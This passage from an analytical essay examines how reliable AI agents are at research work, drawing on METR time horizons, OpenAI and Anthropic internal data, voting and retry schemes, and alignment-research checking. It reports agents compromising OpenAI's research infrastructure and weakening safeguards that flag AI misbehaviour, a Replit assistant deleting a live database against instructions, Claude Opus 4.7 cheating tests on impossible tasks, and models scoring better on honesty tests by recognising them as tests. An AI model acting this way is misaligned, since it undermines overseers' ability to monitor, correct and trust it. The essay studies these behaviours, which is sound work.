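METR's own curve fits the results slightly better than the Weibull and implies a much longer 99% horizon, by a factor of 20 according to Ord. On that basis, an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do 17-minute tasks with 99% reliability, compared with 50-second tasks under the Weibull. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's steepness, METR's formula gives ten minutes. These two estimates imply a lag of 21 to 24 months, close to the figure for a constant hazard rate.

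The curves are close in the middle, where the data are, and diverge at the ends. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible a priori, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain. The Weibull is hard to trust for very short tasks. Applied to METR's contractors, with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half and a shape of 0.37, it implies that professionals fail 12% of tasks that take one minute and 1% of tasks that take a twentieth of a second. The second figure is not credible, and the 50 seconds for AI comes from the same kind of extrapolation.

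Measuring the 99% horizon directly would take far more tasks than METR has. By the rule of three, showing that an agent fails no more than 1% of tasks of a given length requires it to pass about 300 different tasks of that length without a failure. Fithian had 228 tasks across all lengths. Running each task six times does not solve the problem, because an agent that passes a task once is likely to pass it again.

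METR gives this as one of its reasons for not publishing a 99% horizon. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks become a serious problem too, because a few broken answer keys would hide the difference between 98% and 99%, as wrong labels did on ImageNet. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have done so. That is reasonable, but we can't work out the current 99% horizon from its growth rate alone.

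Fithian's flat stretch could make the lag shorter than any of these curves imply. If 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, an agent that reaches 99% on the shorter ones should soon reach it on the longer ones. Reaching 99% would become harder on tasks longer than 30 minutes.

### Reliability apart from accuracy

Time horizons measure only success and failure, whereas Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to calculate 12 scores for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They found that overall reliability improved more slowly than accuracy. The leading developers' models had similar overall reliability, so the slow improvement was not due to one company.

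How much evidence this gives of a stall depends on how the scores are calculated. Outcome consistency, for example, is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated runs of a task in which the agent succeeds, so an agent that always fails a task gets a perfect score of 1. If a newer version succeeds four times out of five, *p* is 0.8 and the score drops to 0.36, even though most users would prefer the newer version. As agents learn to do tasks that used to be impossible for them, they go through a period of succeeding only sometimes, which lowers their consistency score until they have nearly mastered those tasks.

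Consistency also includes whether the agent takes the same actions in the same order and uses similar amounts of time and money on each run. A company that has to audit its agents would want this, but a researcher might not, since trying different approaches across runs is a good way to solve a hard problem. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may leave this part out for creative work.

Their robustness scores are ratios, so an agent whose accuracy drops from 90% to 81% when its tools malfunction gets the same score, 0.9, as one whose accuracy drops from 50% to 45%. With malfunctioning tools, however, the first agent fails on 19% of tasks and the second on 55%. Someone deciding whether to rely on an agent needs the failure rates too.

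Predictability is the most useful of these measures for supervision, because it shows whether people can tell which work to check. It compares an agent's stated confidence with its results and penalises the squared difference. An agent that gets 60% of its tasks right scores 0.67 if it always states 90% confidence, and 0.76 if it always states 60%. To score 1, it would have to state 100% confidence on every task it gets right and 0% on every task it gets wrong. Such an agent could pass the tasks it would fail to a person and do the rest alone, whatever its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues name predictability and consistency as the two areas that most need work.

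The overall score excludes safety because averaging would hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have an excellent average. In one of the real failures cited, an AI assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

The study is good evidence that higher accuracy does not by itself make agents predictable or consistent. It is weaker evidence of a stall, because the scores do not reflect how often an agent fails. It also predates Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and includes no human results on the same tasks.

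### Are people more reliable on the same tasks?

A stall ends when AI fails as rarely as typical people do, even if it hasn't reached 99% reliability. METR's contractors failed often, and the agents quickly caught up with them. To compare the two, assume a shape of 0.37 for people and 0.6 for AI, which is in the middle of the range where the curves fit reasonably well. The contractors, with a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, would then fail 45% of one-hour tasks, while an agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would fail 12%.

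An agent needs a horizon of 1.3 hours to match the contractors on one-hour tasks, and 3.1 hours to match them on ten-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below both horizons in early 2025. GPT-5 had passed 1.3 hours by August, and Opus 4.5 had passed 3.1 hours by December. By this measure, agents went from below human reliability to above it within a year, without a long period near it. An agent with a 16-hour horizon would be more reliable than the contractors on every task shorter than about 720 hours.

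That conclusion depends heavily on who the people were. The contractors had never seen the projects, worked under time pressure, and may have lacked the skill a task required. On some tasks, no one succeeded. Careful engineers working on their own systems would surely fail less than 45% of the time at jobs that should take them an hour.

Suppose such engineers had a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a success curve of the same shape. The agent with the 16-hour horizon would then be more reliable than the engineers only on tasks shorter than about four hours, instead of 720 hours. On a two-week project of 80 hours, the engineers would succeed 41% of the time and the agent 16%. To match them on that project, the agent would need a horizon of about 50 hours, which it would reach in six months at the current pace. A stronger human comparison group therefore delays equal reliability by about a year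 on tasks that software can check. The delay on work that needs judgment is unknown, because nobody has measured how often good researchers fail at it.

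## Records of AI at work in research

In 2026, AI companies began to publish how often agents succeed at the tasks their own researchers give them. Unlike test tasks, which designers choose so that someone can score them, these are whatever the researchers need done. These records are closer than METR's tests to the job in OpenAI's plan, and they show agents succeeding much less often.

### Success rates inside OpenAI

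OpenAI's September 2026 post *Research acceleration* covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents between January and July. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long it estimated a person would take, had an AI agent judge whether each one succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose, but more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed a person to step in at least once.

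A second post with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), followed on 18 November and used an updated method. It estimates how often agents finished with no human intervention at all, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

| Time a person would need | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

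We can turn these numbers into rough time horizons. If we place each group at its geometric middle (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fit METR's curve, the 50% horizon rises from 51 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. The Weibull curve from Hamilton's analysis gives 35 minutes and 2.2 hours, a doubling every 3.7 months, which is almost exactly the pace of METR's tests but from a much lower starting point.

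OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could change the success rate considerably even if the agents stayed the same. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers split their requests evenly between the two, the agents would succeed 52% of the time. If the researchers then began writing most of the difficult code themselves, so that three quarters of their requests were about monitoring, the same agents would succeed 66% of the time. People also trust better agents with harder work, which can hide some of the improvement.

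The researchers evidently find the agents worth using. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, partly because of a switch to more expensive models. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers criticised the agents' judgement in interviews and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas they discussed from GPT-6 Astra's development, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge over AI in ideas.

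In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's own AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

### Why benchmarks suggest much longer tasks

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do at work. Naam converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, into the 80% horizon that METR's tests would be expected to show. Naam then divides that horizon by the length of real task that agents complete 80% of the time inside the company, using OpenAI's November post and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times at Google.

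Naam also estimates that the best model available on 1 September had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. OpenAI's success rates support the 12-minute figure. Extrapolating the October figures to 80% success gives 16 minutes with METR's curve and 10 minutes with the Weibull.

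The 26.7-hour figure is less certain. METR's November results suggest an 80% horizon closer to ten hours, which would reduce the two larger ratios to about 50 and 66. The ratios of 33 and 41 are also fairer because they match each company with its own models, while the two larger ratios compare the best model from any company with what OpenAI and Google use in-house.

Even those ratios compare two different kinds of measurement. METR times people who are new to a project, whereas OpenAI estimates how long a task would take a person. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code and works four times as fast as a newcomer, that alone would explain a factor of four, because a task that counts as an hour for METR would count as 15 minutes for OpenAI.

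One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that some real tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to fix a bug that is really a hardware fault, or to reproduce a result that was a fluke. Benchmark designers try to remove such tasks, but including them can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 10% of requests are impossible, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve with a steepness of 1, this halves the horizon. If 15% are impossible, the horizon falls to a quarter, and if 20% are, no agent can have an 80% horizon.

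If missing context and impossible tasks each accounted for a fourfold difference, together they would explain a factor of 16 in the 33-fold gap between the benchmark and the office, leaving a factor of about two. Nobody has measured either effect in OpenAI's data, so this shows only that the gap doesn't have to mean the benchmarks are wrong about the models. Naam's practical point still holds, because an agent at work has to cope with missing context and bad requests, whoever is to blame for them.

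The other two objections are about the choice of index and the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam could use little data from Anthropic because it had not published comparable figures, and called on it to publish them. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and working on it.

Whether the gap is growing matters more for a forecast. A constant ratio of 33 is a lag of about five doublings, which take 18 months at METR's current pace and about 25 months if the horizon doubles every five months. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. The published success rates leave this uncertain. Under METR's curve, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16 between March and October, while under the Weibull curve it roughly tripled, from 3 minutes to 10.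 The two curves agree fairly well for tasks of a few hours, but their estimates for tasks of a few minutes are guesses.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team interviewed about 15 employees. It also reviewed test results for unreleased models, records of computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

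METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which its models' scores had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

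Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested this may be because the index understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. In the first case, some of the acceleration would be an artefact of the index.

A company's progress can speed up because of AI, but also because it hires more people or buys more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's measured rate of progress was 1.9 times its old rate, so this guess implies that it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR called the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and thought that other causes had played a larger part in late 2025.

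Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on missing evidence. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Even with all the evidence, researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

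Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest earlier rate of progress, if AI is plausibly the cause, so it matters whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above two. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speedup had not reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation and did not see the redacted evidence. The uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3, so the data can hardly establish whether the speedup is above or below two.

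### How research speeds up while agents keep failing

A failed attempt costs a researcher only the time spent on setting it up and finding out that it failed. Suppose a job would take three hours by hand. The researcher spends half an hour briefing an agent and checking its work, and does the job personally if the agent fails. With a success rate of *p*, the expected time is:

0.5 + 3 × (1 − *p*) hours

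At OpenAI's March success rate of 23%, this comes to 2.8 hours, which saves 11 minutes. At October's 46%, it is 2.1 hours, which saves 53 minutes. Doubling the success rate more than quadruples the time saved, although the agent still fails more often than it succeeds.

The time saved by delegating depends heavily on how long checking takes. At a 46% success rate, delegation stops saving time once briefing and checking together take more than 83 minutes. Monitoring a training run is easy to check if the agent points to the moment when something went wrong. A subtle change to an experiment's design may take longer to check than to make. The calculation also holds only if the researcher catches every failure, and a missed one can waste far more than three hours.

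Agent failures waste less work when a researcher steps in partway, because correcting the first mistake avoids having to redo everything. Running several agents at once also makes each failure matter less. In October, agents at OpenAI ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, and more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Nobody could check that much work line by line, but a researcher trying four ways to fix a problem needs only one to succeed, provided it is obvious which one did.

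OpenAI asked 101 of its staff what they would give up to keep such agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If the remaining 60% would get as much done with agents as the whole team does without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. This is weak evidence, because people are not very good at judging their own productivity and the choice was hypothetical. Still, the 1.7 figure is not far from METR's estimate for a different company.

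The amount of code has grown much faster than that. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Kwa still concludes that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents must have more than doubled each researcher's output. This conclusion depends on a line of code being worth as much as it used to be, so the true gain is smaller if agents write long-winded code. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

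Anthropic also estimates the share of its research that Claude leads, meaning Claude completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises. The Rundown AI reports that this share was 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude produced some of the ratings behind this figure, which is a reason for caution.

The parts of research that agents do badly limit the overall gain, as Amdahl's law predicts. OpenAI expects research as a whole to speed up less than coding and experiments have, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. Computing power also limits the gain. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what agents wrote for OpenAI's researchers between January and August. But agents did help with ordinary problems. Several teams that had held office hours for researchers with broken experiments saw attendance fall during 2026,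 and one team ended them to work on other improvements.

If METR is right about Anthropic, AI that fails at many of the tasks researchers give it can still speed up the development of its successor. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes is therefore poor evidence that AI research will stay at its present level for long.

### Freelance projects and the work of checking

Outside the AI companies, the Remote Labor Index also shows fast progress and frequent failure. Between October 2025 and November 2026, acceptable projects became about 16 times as common, but the best agent's failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 58.7%, a gain of about a fifth of a nine of reliability.

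*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025), which introduced the index, also reports why evaluators rejected the early agents' work. Some agents delivered corrupt or empty files, or left out parts of what the client had ordered, such as most of a video. Other projects were complete but looked amateurish or were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape from one picture to the next. A freelancer who opened the files before sending them would have caught many of these faults. Agents that learned to inspect their own work could therefore improve a lot without getting better at design. The projects that a much stronger model still fails may have less obvious faults.

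As AI makes the early stages of research easier, testing and checking are likely to become the bottleneck. A chemist who gets 20 plausible ideas in a morning still has to make the compounds. In AI research, more of the tests can run on computers, but somebody still has to decide whether the results mean what they seem to.

When AI produces many results at once, checking them can take a lot of work. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released mathematics results from an internal model, many with proofs that a computer can check. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others. More corrections followed later in the month.

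### What daily use and tests each reveal

The most serious failures at OpenAI in 2026 would barely change a success rate. If agents complete a thousand tasks and disable a safeguard during one of them, the success rate can still be 99.9%. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. In October, it reported that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI.

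Daily use is the only practical way to find out how often serious incidents occur. Showing that they occur in fewer than one task in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests, which METR would struggle to build, but 500 researchers who each delegate four tasks a day reach that number in a day and a half. The incidents are hard to notice, however, because an agent that weakens monitoring also makes its own behaviour harder to see.

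Tests are much better than work records at showing whether models have improved, because every model faces the same tasks. A company could get some of that benefit from its own records by saving a few hundred real requests, including the impossible ones, and running each new model on them. It could also ask its researchers to attempt a sample without AI. Without that comparison, nobody can say whether an agent that finishes 46% of such requests unaided is far below a typical researcher or fairly close to one.

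## Whether research tolerates errors that driving does not

In early 2016, Paul Christiano bet at even odds that people would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten American cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed that he made about a dozen similar bets, and he lost them. Phoenix was the only city that clearly qualified by the deadline. He had initially put the probability at 60%, but lowered it to below 50% by 2018.

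Looking back in 2023, he thought 30% to 40% would have been a sensible estimate, and 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. He also doubted the common story that the whole field had been wildly overconfident. Most of the experts he had spoken to thought 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars thought it was crazy.

Christiano thought driving was an unusual job even for people, so the many people who concluded from self-driving that reliability will hold AI back in every job were putting too much weight on one example. Most of driving is easy, and the most important part is avoiding a serious mistake in the few hard minutes. Drivers also make a long series of snap judgments that they can't try out first, whereas a software engineer can write and run a test, think about the result and rewrite the code before a customer sees it.

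Christiano pointed out that in software engineering, exceptional moments matter more for the opportunities they offer than for the mistakes they might bring. The same is true of much research. A team that tries 100 ideas can discard 99 if the other one works, but a driver can't make up for a fatal crash by driving superbly for the next month.

Christiano conceded to the pessimists that the gap between "pretty good" and good enough to use is much bigger than benchmarks suggest, and he expected to see it throughout machine learning. He had underestimated it in self-driving, and a few times in his own field before he had years of experience there. The difference between METR's time horizons and the success rates inside OpenAI is an example of this gap.

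He also rejected the assumption that driving is easier than science and that AI should therefore master it much sooner. Evolution made people excellent at seeing and reacting quickly, so driving may be as hard for a machine as engineering or research, or harder. One critic of OpenAI's alignment plan disagreed, and offered to bet that AI would be able to drive from New York to San Francisco no more than three months after it could make a major contribution to alignment research.

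### Karpathy's decade of agents

Andrej Karpathy took nearly the opposite view in October 2025. People in the industry were talking about the year of agents, but he told Patel it would be the decade of agents. He said a useful agent would be like an employee or an intern, and that agents couldn't do that sort of work yet because they lacked intelligence, used computers poorly, and did not remember what people told them. His ten-year estimate was an intuition based on about 15 years of watching AI predictions succeed and fail.

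Karpathy was cautious partly because of the "march of nines" at Tesla, since he thought serious software was as unforgiving of mistakes as driving. Patel had heard the opposite argument, that a human driver makes a mistake only about once in seven years and nobody expects a programmer to be that reliable. But at the rate OpenAI reported for October 2026, agents working for 500 researchers would get through seven years' worth of working days in less than a day. If they made one disastrous mistake in that much work, the company would have more than one disaster a day.

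Karpathy's working habits changed within two months of the interview. In November 2025 he was writing about 80% of his code by hand, and in December agents were writing 80% of it, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. Fortune (2026) reported that by March he had hardly typed a line of code since December. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work* describes an agent that built him a video dashboard in 30 minutes, a job that would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

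This is one programmer's account, but it is evidence against a ten-year wait for useful coding agents, since he had forecast that wait himself and was relying on agents by the end of the year. It is much weaker evidence against his point about reliability, because he still advised people to watch the agents "like a hawk" on code that mattered. The agents no longer made simple syntax errors, but they made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they did not ask when something was unclear. They became useful to him before they became reliable because he could read and correct their code, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

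### Retries with a checker

If a perfect checker can recognise a correct answer, an unreliable agent can simply keep trying. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* on each independent try succeeds at least once in *n* tries with probability:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Each additional nine of reliability then takes only 3.3 more tries, whereas a self-driving developer may need 10 or 100 times as much data for the next nine. Even an agent that succeeds one time in ten reaches 99.9% after 66 tries. Mathematicians who can check proofs by computer and programmers with very good tests are close to being able to reliably identify the successful try.

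But the tries have to be independent, and often they are not. GPT-5 always failed about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so no number of tries could raise its success rate there above about 67%. Solving those tasks would take a better model or a different approach.

Most checkers also make mistakes. Suppose a checker always accepts a correct answer but lets through a fraction *f* of the wrong ones, and the agent tries again until something passes. The chance that the accepted answer is correct is:

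*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

| Wrong answers the checker lets through | Agent right half the time | Agent right one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.0% | 91.7% |
| 1 in 20 | 95.2% | 69.0% |

More tries cannot improve these numbers, because the agent has already stopped at the first answer that passed. The limit is now the checker's reliability, which matters most on hard problems, where wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones. For example, if nine papers in ten are bad, a reviewer who catches 19 out of 20 bad papers will still be wrong about almost a third of the papers they accept.

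Retrying can also reward cheating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. If each try independently carried that risk, the chance of at least one attempt to cheat in ten tries would be 99.7%. A researcher who didn't know the task was impossible and set the agent to run until the tests passed might well end up with code that cheats them.

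### Votes without a checker

When there is no checker, several copies of an agent can answer the same question and go with the majority. If 11 copies are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, voting cuts the error rate from 20% to 1.2%.

But copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share some misconceptions. Suppose every copy gives the same wrong answer to 5% of the questions, errors on the other questions are independent, and each copy is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is now wrong 5.3% of the time. A vote among 1,001 copies would still be wrong 5% of the time, and it would be unanimous on exactly the questions that every copy got wrong.

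Different models, or the same model with differently worded instructions, may share fewer errors. People share misconceptions too. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the aether. A poll of physicists at the time would have supported this mistaken belief. Experiments and a better theory eventually changed their minds.

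### A million steps without an error

When errors are nearly independent, voting can greatly reduce the error rate. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to write out the whole solution at once did well up to five or six discs, or at most 63 moves, and almost always failed beyond that.

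The researchers gave every move to a fresh copy of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each copy received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and had to give the next move and the resulting position. For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. It threw out answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these usually reflected errors in the model's reasoning. The system completed all the moves without an error.

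If each answer is right with probability *p* and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the chance that the right answer wins is at least:

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*) / *p*)^*k*)

A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would make about 1,050 mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the chance of a wrong move to one in a billion and gives a 99.9% chance of finishing perfectly. Even a model that gets one move in ten wrong would have about a 98% chance with a lead of eight. So a system can complete a long task even if its model has a fixed error rate, despite what the formula for a chain of steps might imply. Here the remedy was to use more copies of a weak model rather than a stronger one.

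The doubtful assumption was that errors on repeated attempts at the same move were independent. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 sampled moves and found none that it got wrong both times. By the rule of three, this result was still consistent with up to three shared errors per 10,000 moves, or about 300 in the full puzzle. In the full run, the first two answers were both wrong on more moves than chance would predict. Discarding long and misformatted answers removed some of these cases, and one move took 18 rounds of voting.

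The method worked because the puzzle divides into small steps and the researchers already knew a strategy that solves it. Even after half a million moves, a copy only needed to know where the discs were. Each step was so small that the right answer was by far the most common one, and a computer could count the votes because two moves are either identical or different. If a model is right only 40% of the time and its wrong answers all match, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes lowers its accuracy to 23%.

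Some parts of research can be broken up like this, such as converting a large set of files or repeating an analysis on many datasets. Choosing what to study is harder to divide. Two good research plans are rarely identical, so somebody has to judge whether they agree before counting votes. Meyerson and colleagues tested whether agents could carry out a plan, which they distinguish from having the insight behind it. In early experiments, they also let agents vote on how to split up a problem. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers, but those answers are also easy to check.

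### Research that is hard to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. The easiest kind to evaluate aims to improve a number, such as how well a model predicts text. Ordinary science is harder, because people have to decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. But scientists have a good record of reaching agreement, which Carlsmith credits to repeated experiments and to formal methods such as mathematics. The hardest kind is conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where neither is available when people need an answer, so they can only think and argue.

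This classification depends on how people can check an idea, not on how hard it was to think of. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because others could test its predictions. By the same standard, a modest argument about how a superintelligent system would behave counts if nobody can test it before building the system.

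Much alignment research falls into the easier kinds. Researchers can train a model to deceive, try a method for detecting the deception, and measure the result, all at computer speed. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, as measured by safety benchmarks. The best method against deception did better than ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. Trying repeatedly works well for this kind of research, as long as a better score means a safer model.

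That last judgment is much harder to automate, because a model can score better on an honesty test by recognising that it is a test. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveals the experiment's purpose to the model being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake, so a human reviewer might not think to check for it.

Repeating a flawed experiment can also fail to expose the flaw. One reader of Carlsmith's essay had looked up how long nerve cells take to reabsorb the chemicals they release, and found figures of about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers. The experimenters who got the shorter figure had probably measured how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between the cells, and assumed that this was the same as reabsorption time. Carlsmith replied that once somebody suggests this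 explanation, further experiments can test it. That is true, but an AI reviewer has to think of the explanation first. A person can usually check whether a missing consideration matters once the reviewer names it, but has no comparable way to check a report that nothing is missing.

Research directions are slow to evaluate because results may take years and nobody sees what the alternatives would have produced. METR's staff could reject AI-written research designs as useless to them, but a design that looked useful might still have produced nothing of value.

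Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic. He thinks AI could reach the level of the best human alignment researchers mostly through experimental work, without major conceptual advances that people cannot test. Large amounts of automated experimental work could then help people check conceptual arguments better. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure which kinds of AI assistance help people find them. Other sciences face similar difficulties, so companies that want to automate biology or medicine will also pay to solve them.

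Bowkis and colleagues are more worried, even about AI that has no hidden aims. When developers train a model on people's approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes people notice, so the ones that remain tend to be those people miss. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry. These are arguments rather than measurements, and human research contains undetected errors too. Still, the arguments give a reason to expect that a reviewer who reliably catches colleagues' mistakes will catch fewer of an AI's.

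### Why the same errors matter more in safety research

Capability research, which aims to make AI more able, tolerates mistakes that safety research can't. Carlsmith points out that developers lose time and money on a failed training run, then try again. But if the argument that a powerful system is safe contains an error, they may not discover it until the system does something catastrophic.

An error rate that is fine for some research can be alarming for other research. Suppose AI agents produce 200 findings, each with a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error that nobody notices. If the findings are separate improvements to a model's training, the developer can expect to lose about a thousandth of the benefit. But if a safety argument depends on all 200 being true, it has an 18% chance of being wrong.

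A well-made safety argument would have several lines of evidence, so that it would still hold if one failed. However, this helps only if the lines fail independently. Suppose a developer has ten tests for hidden aims, and each would miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If the tests fail independently, all ten miss it about once in 170,000 cases. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and would all miss the model if that theory were wrong, then a 5% chance that the theory is wrong means at least a 5% chance that they all miss it. Bowkis and colleagues describe the same danger with ten research papers that share an assumption nobody has noticed.

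The contrast between capability and safety research has limits. Capability researchers also need good judgment about which experiments to run, and a failed run on a huge cluster of chips is expensive. Some safety work is as easy to repeat as any programming task. But capability research gets outside corrections that safety research lacks. If a supposed improvement doesn't work, the next model scores badly or customers stop paying for it. A false belief that a model is safe can persist for years while the model behaves well.

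A long tail of errors might therefore not give OpenAI's plan much extra time. If errors delayed useful alignment research and AI that people can no longer supervise by the same amount, the useful period between the two would start later but last no longer. If errors mostly delay trustworthy safety work, while agents that often fail still speed up the building of stronger models, that period gets shorter. On the earlier estimates, an agent takes 22 to 37 months to go from 50% to 99% success on 16-hour tasks, and a developer could train several new generations of models in that time.

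### How long could the near-human period last?

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress had been running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the transition would take about a year and a half, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Before counting any speedup from AI, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to lengthen it. Even at the slower pace, the scenario's near-human period would be much shorter than most of the stalls in other fields.

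In November the group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast for the superhuman researcher was the earliest, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

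The change came largely from METR's assessment of Anthropic, which implies that AI alone adds about 0.7 to the old rate of progress. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Much of the new forecast therefore depends on METR's uncertain guess about how much of the speedup comes from AI.

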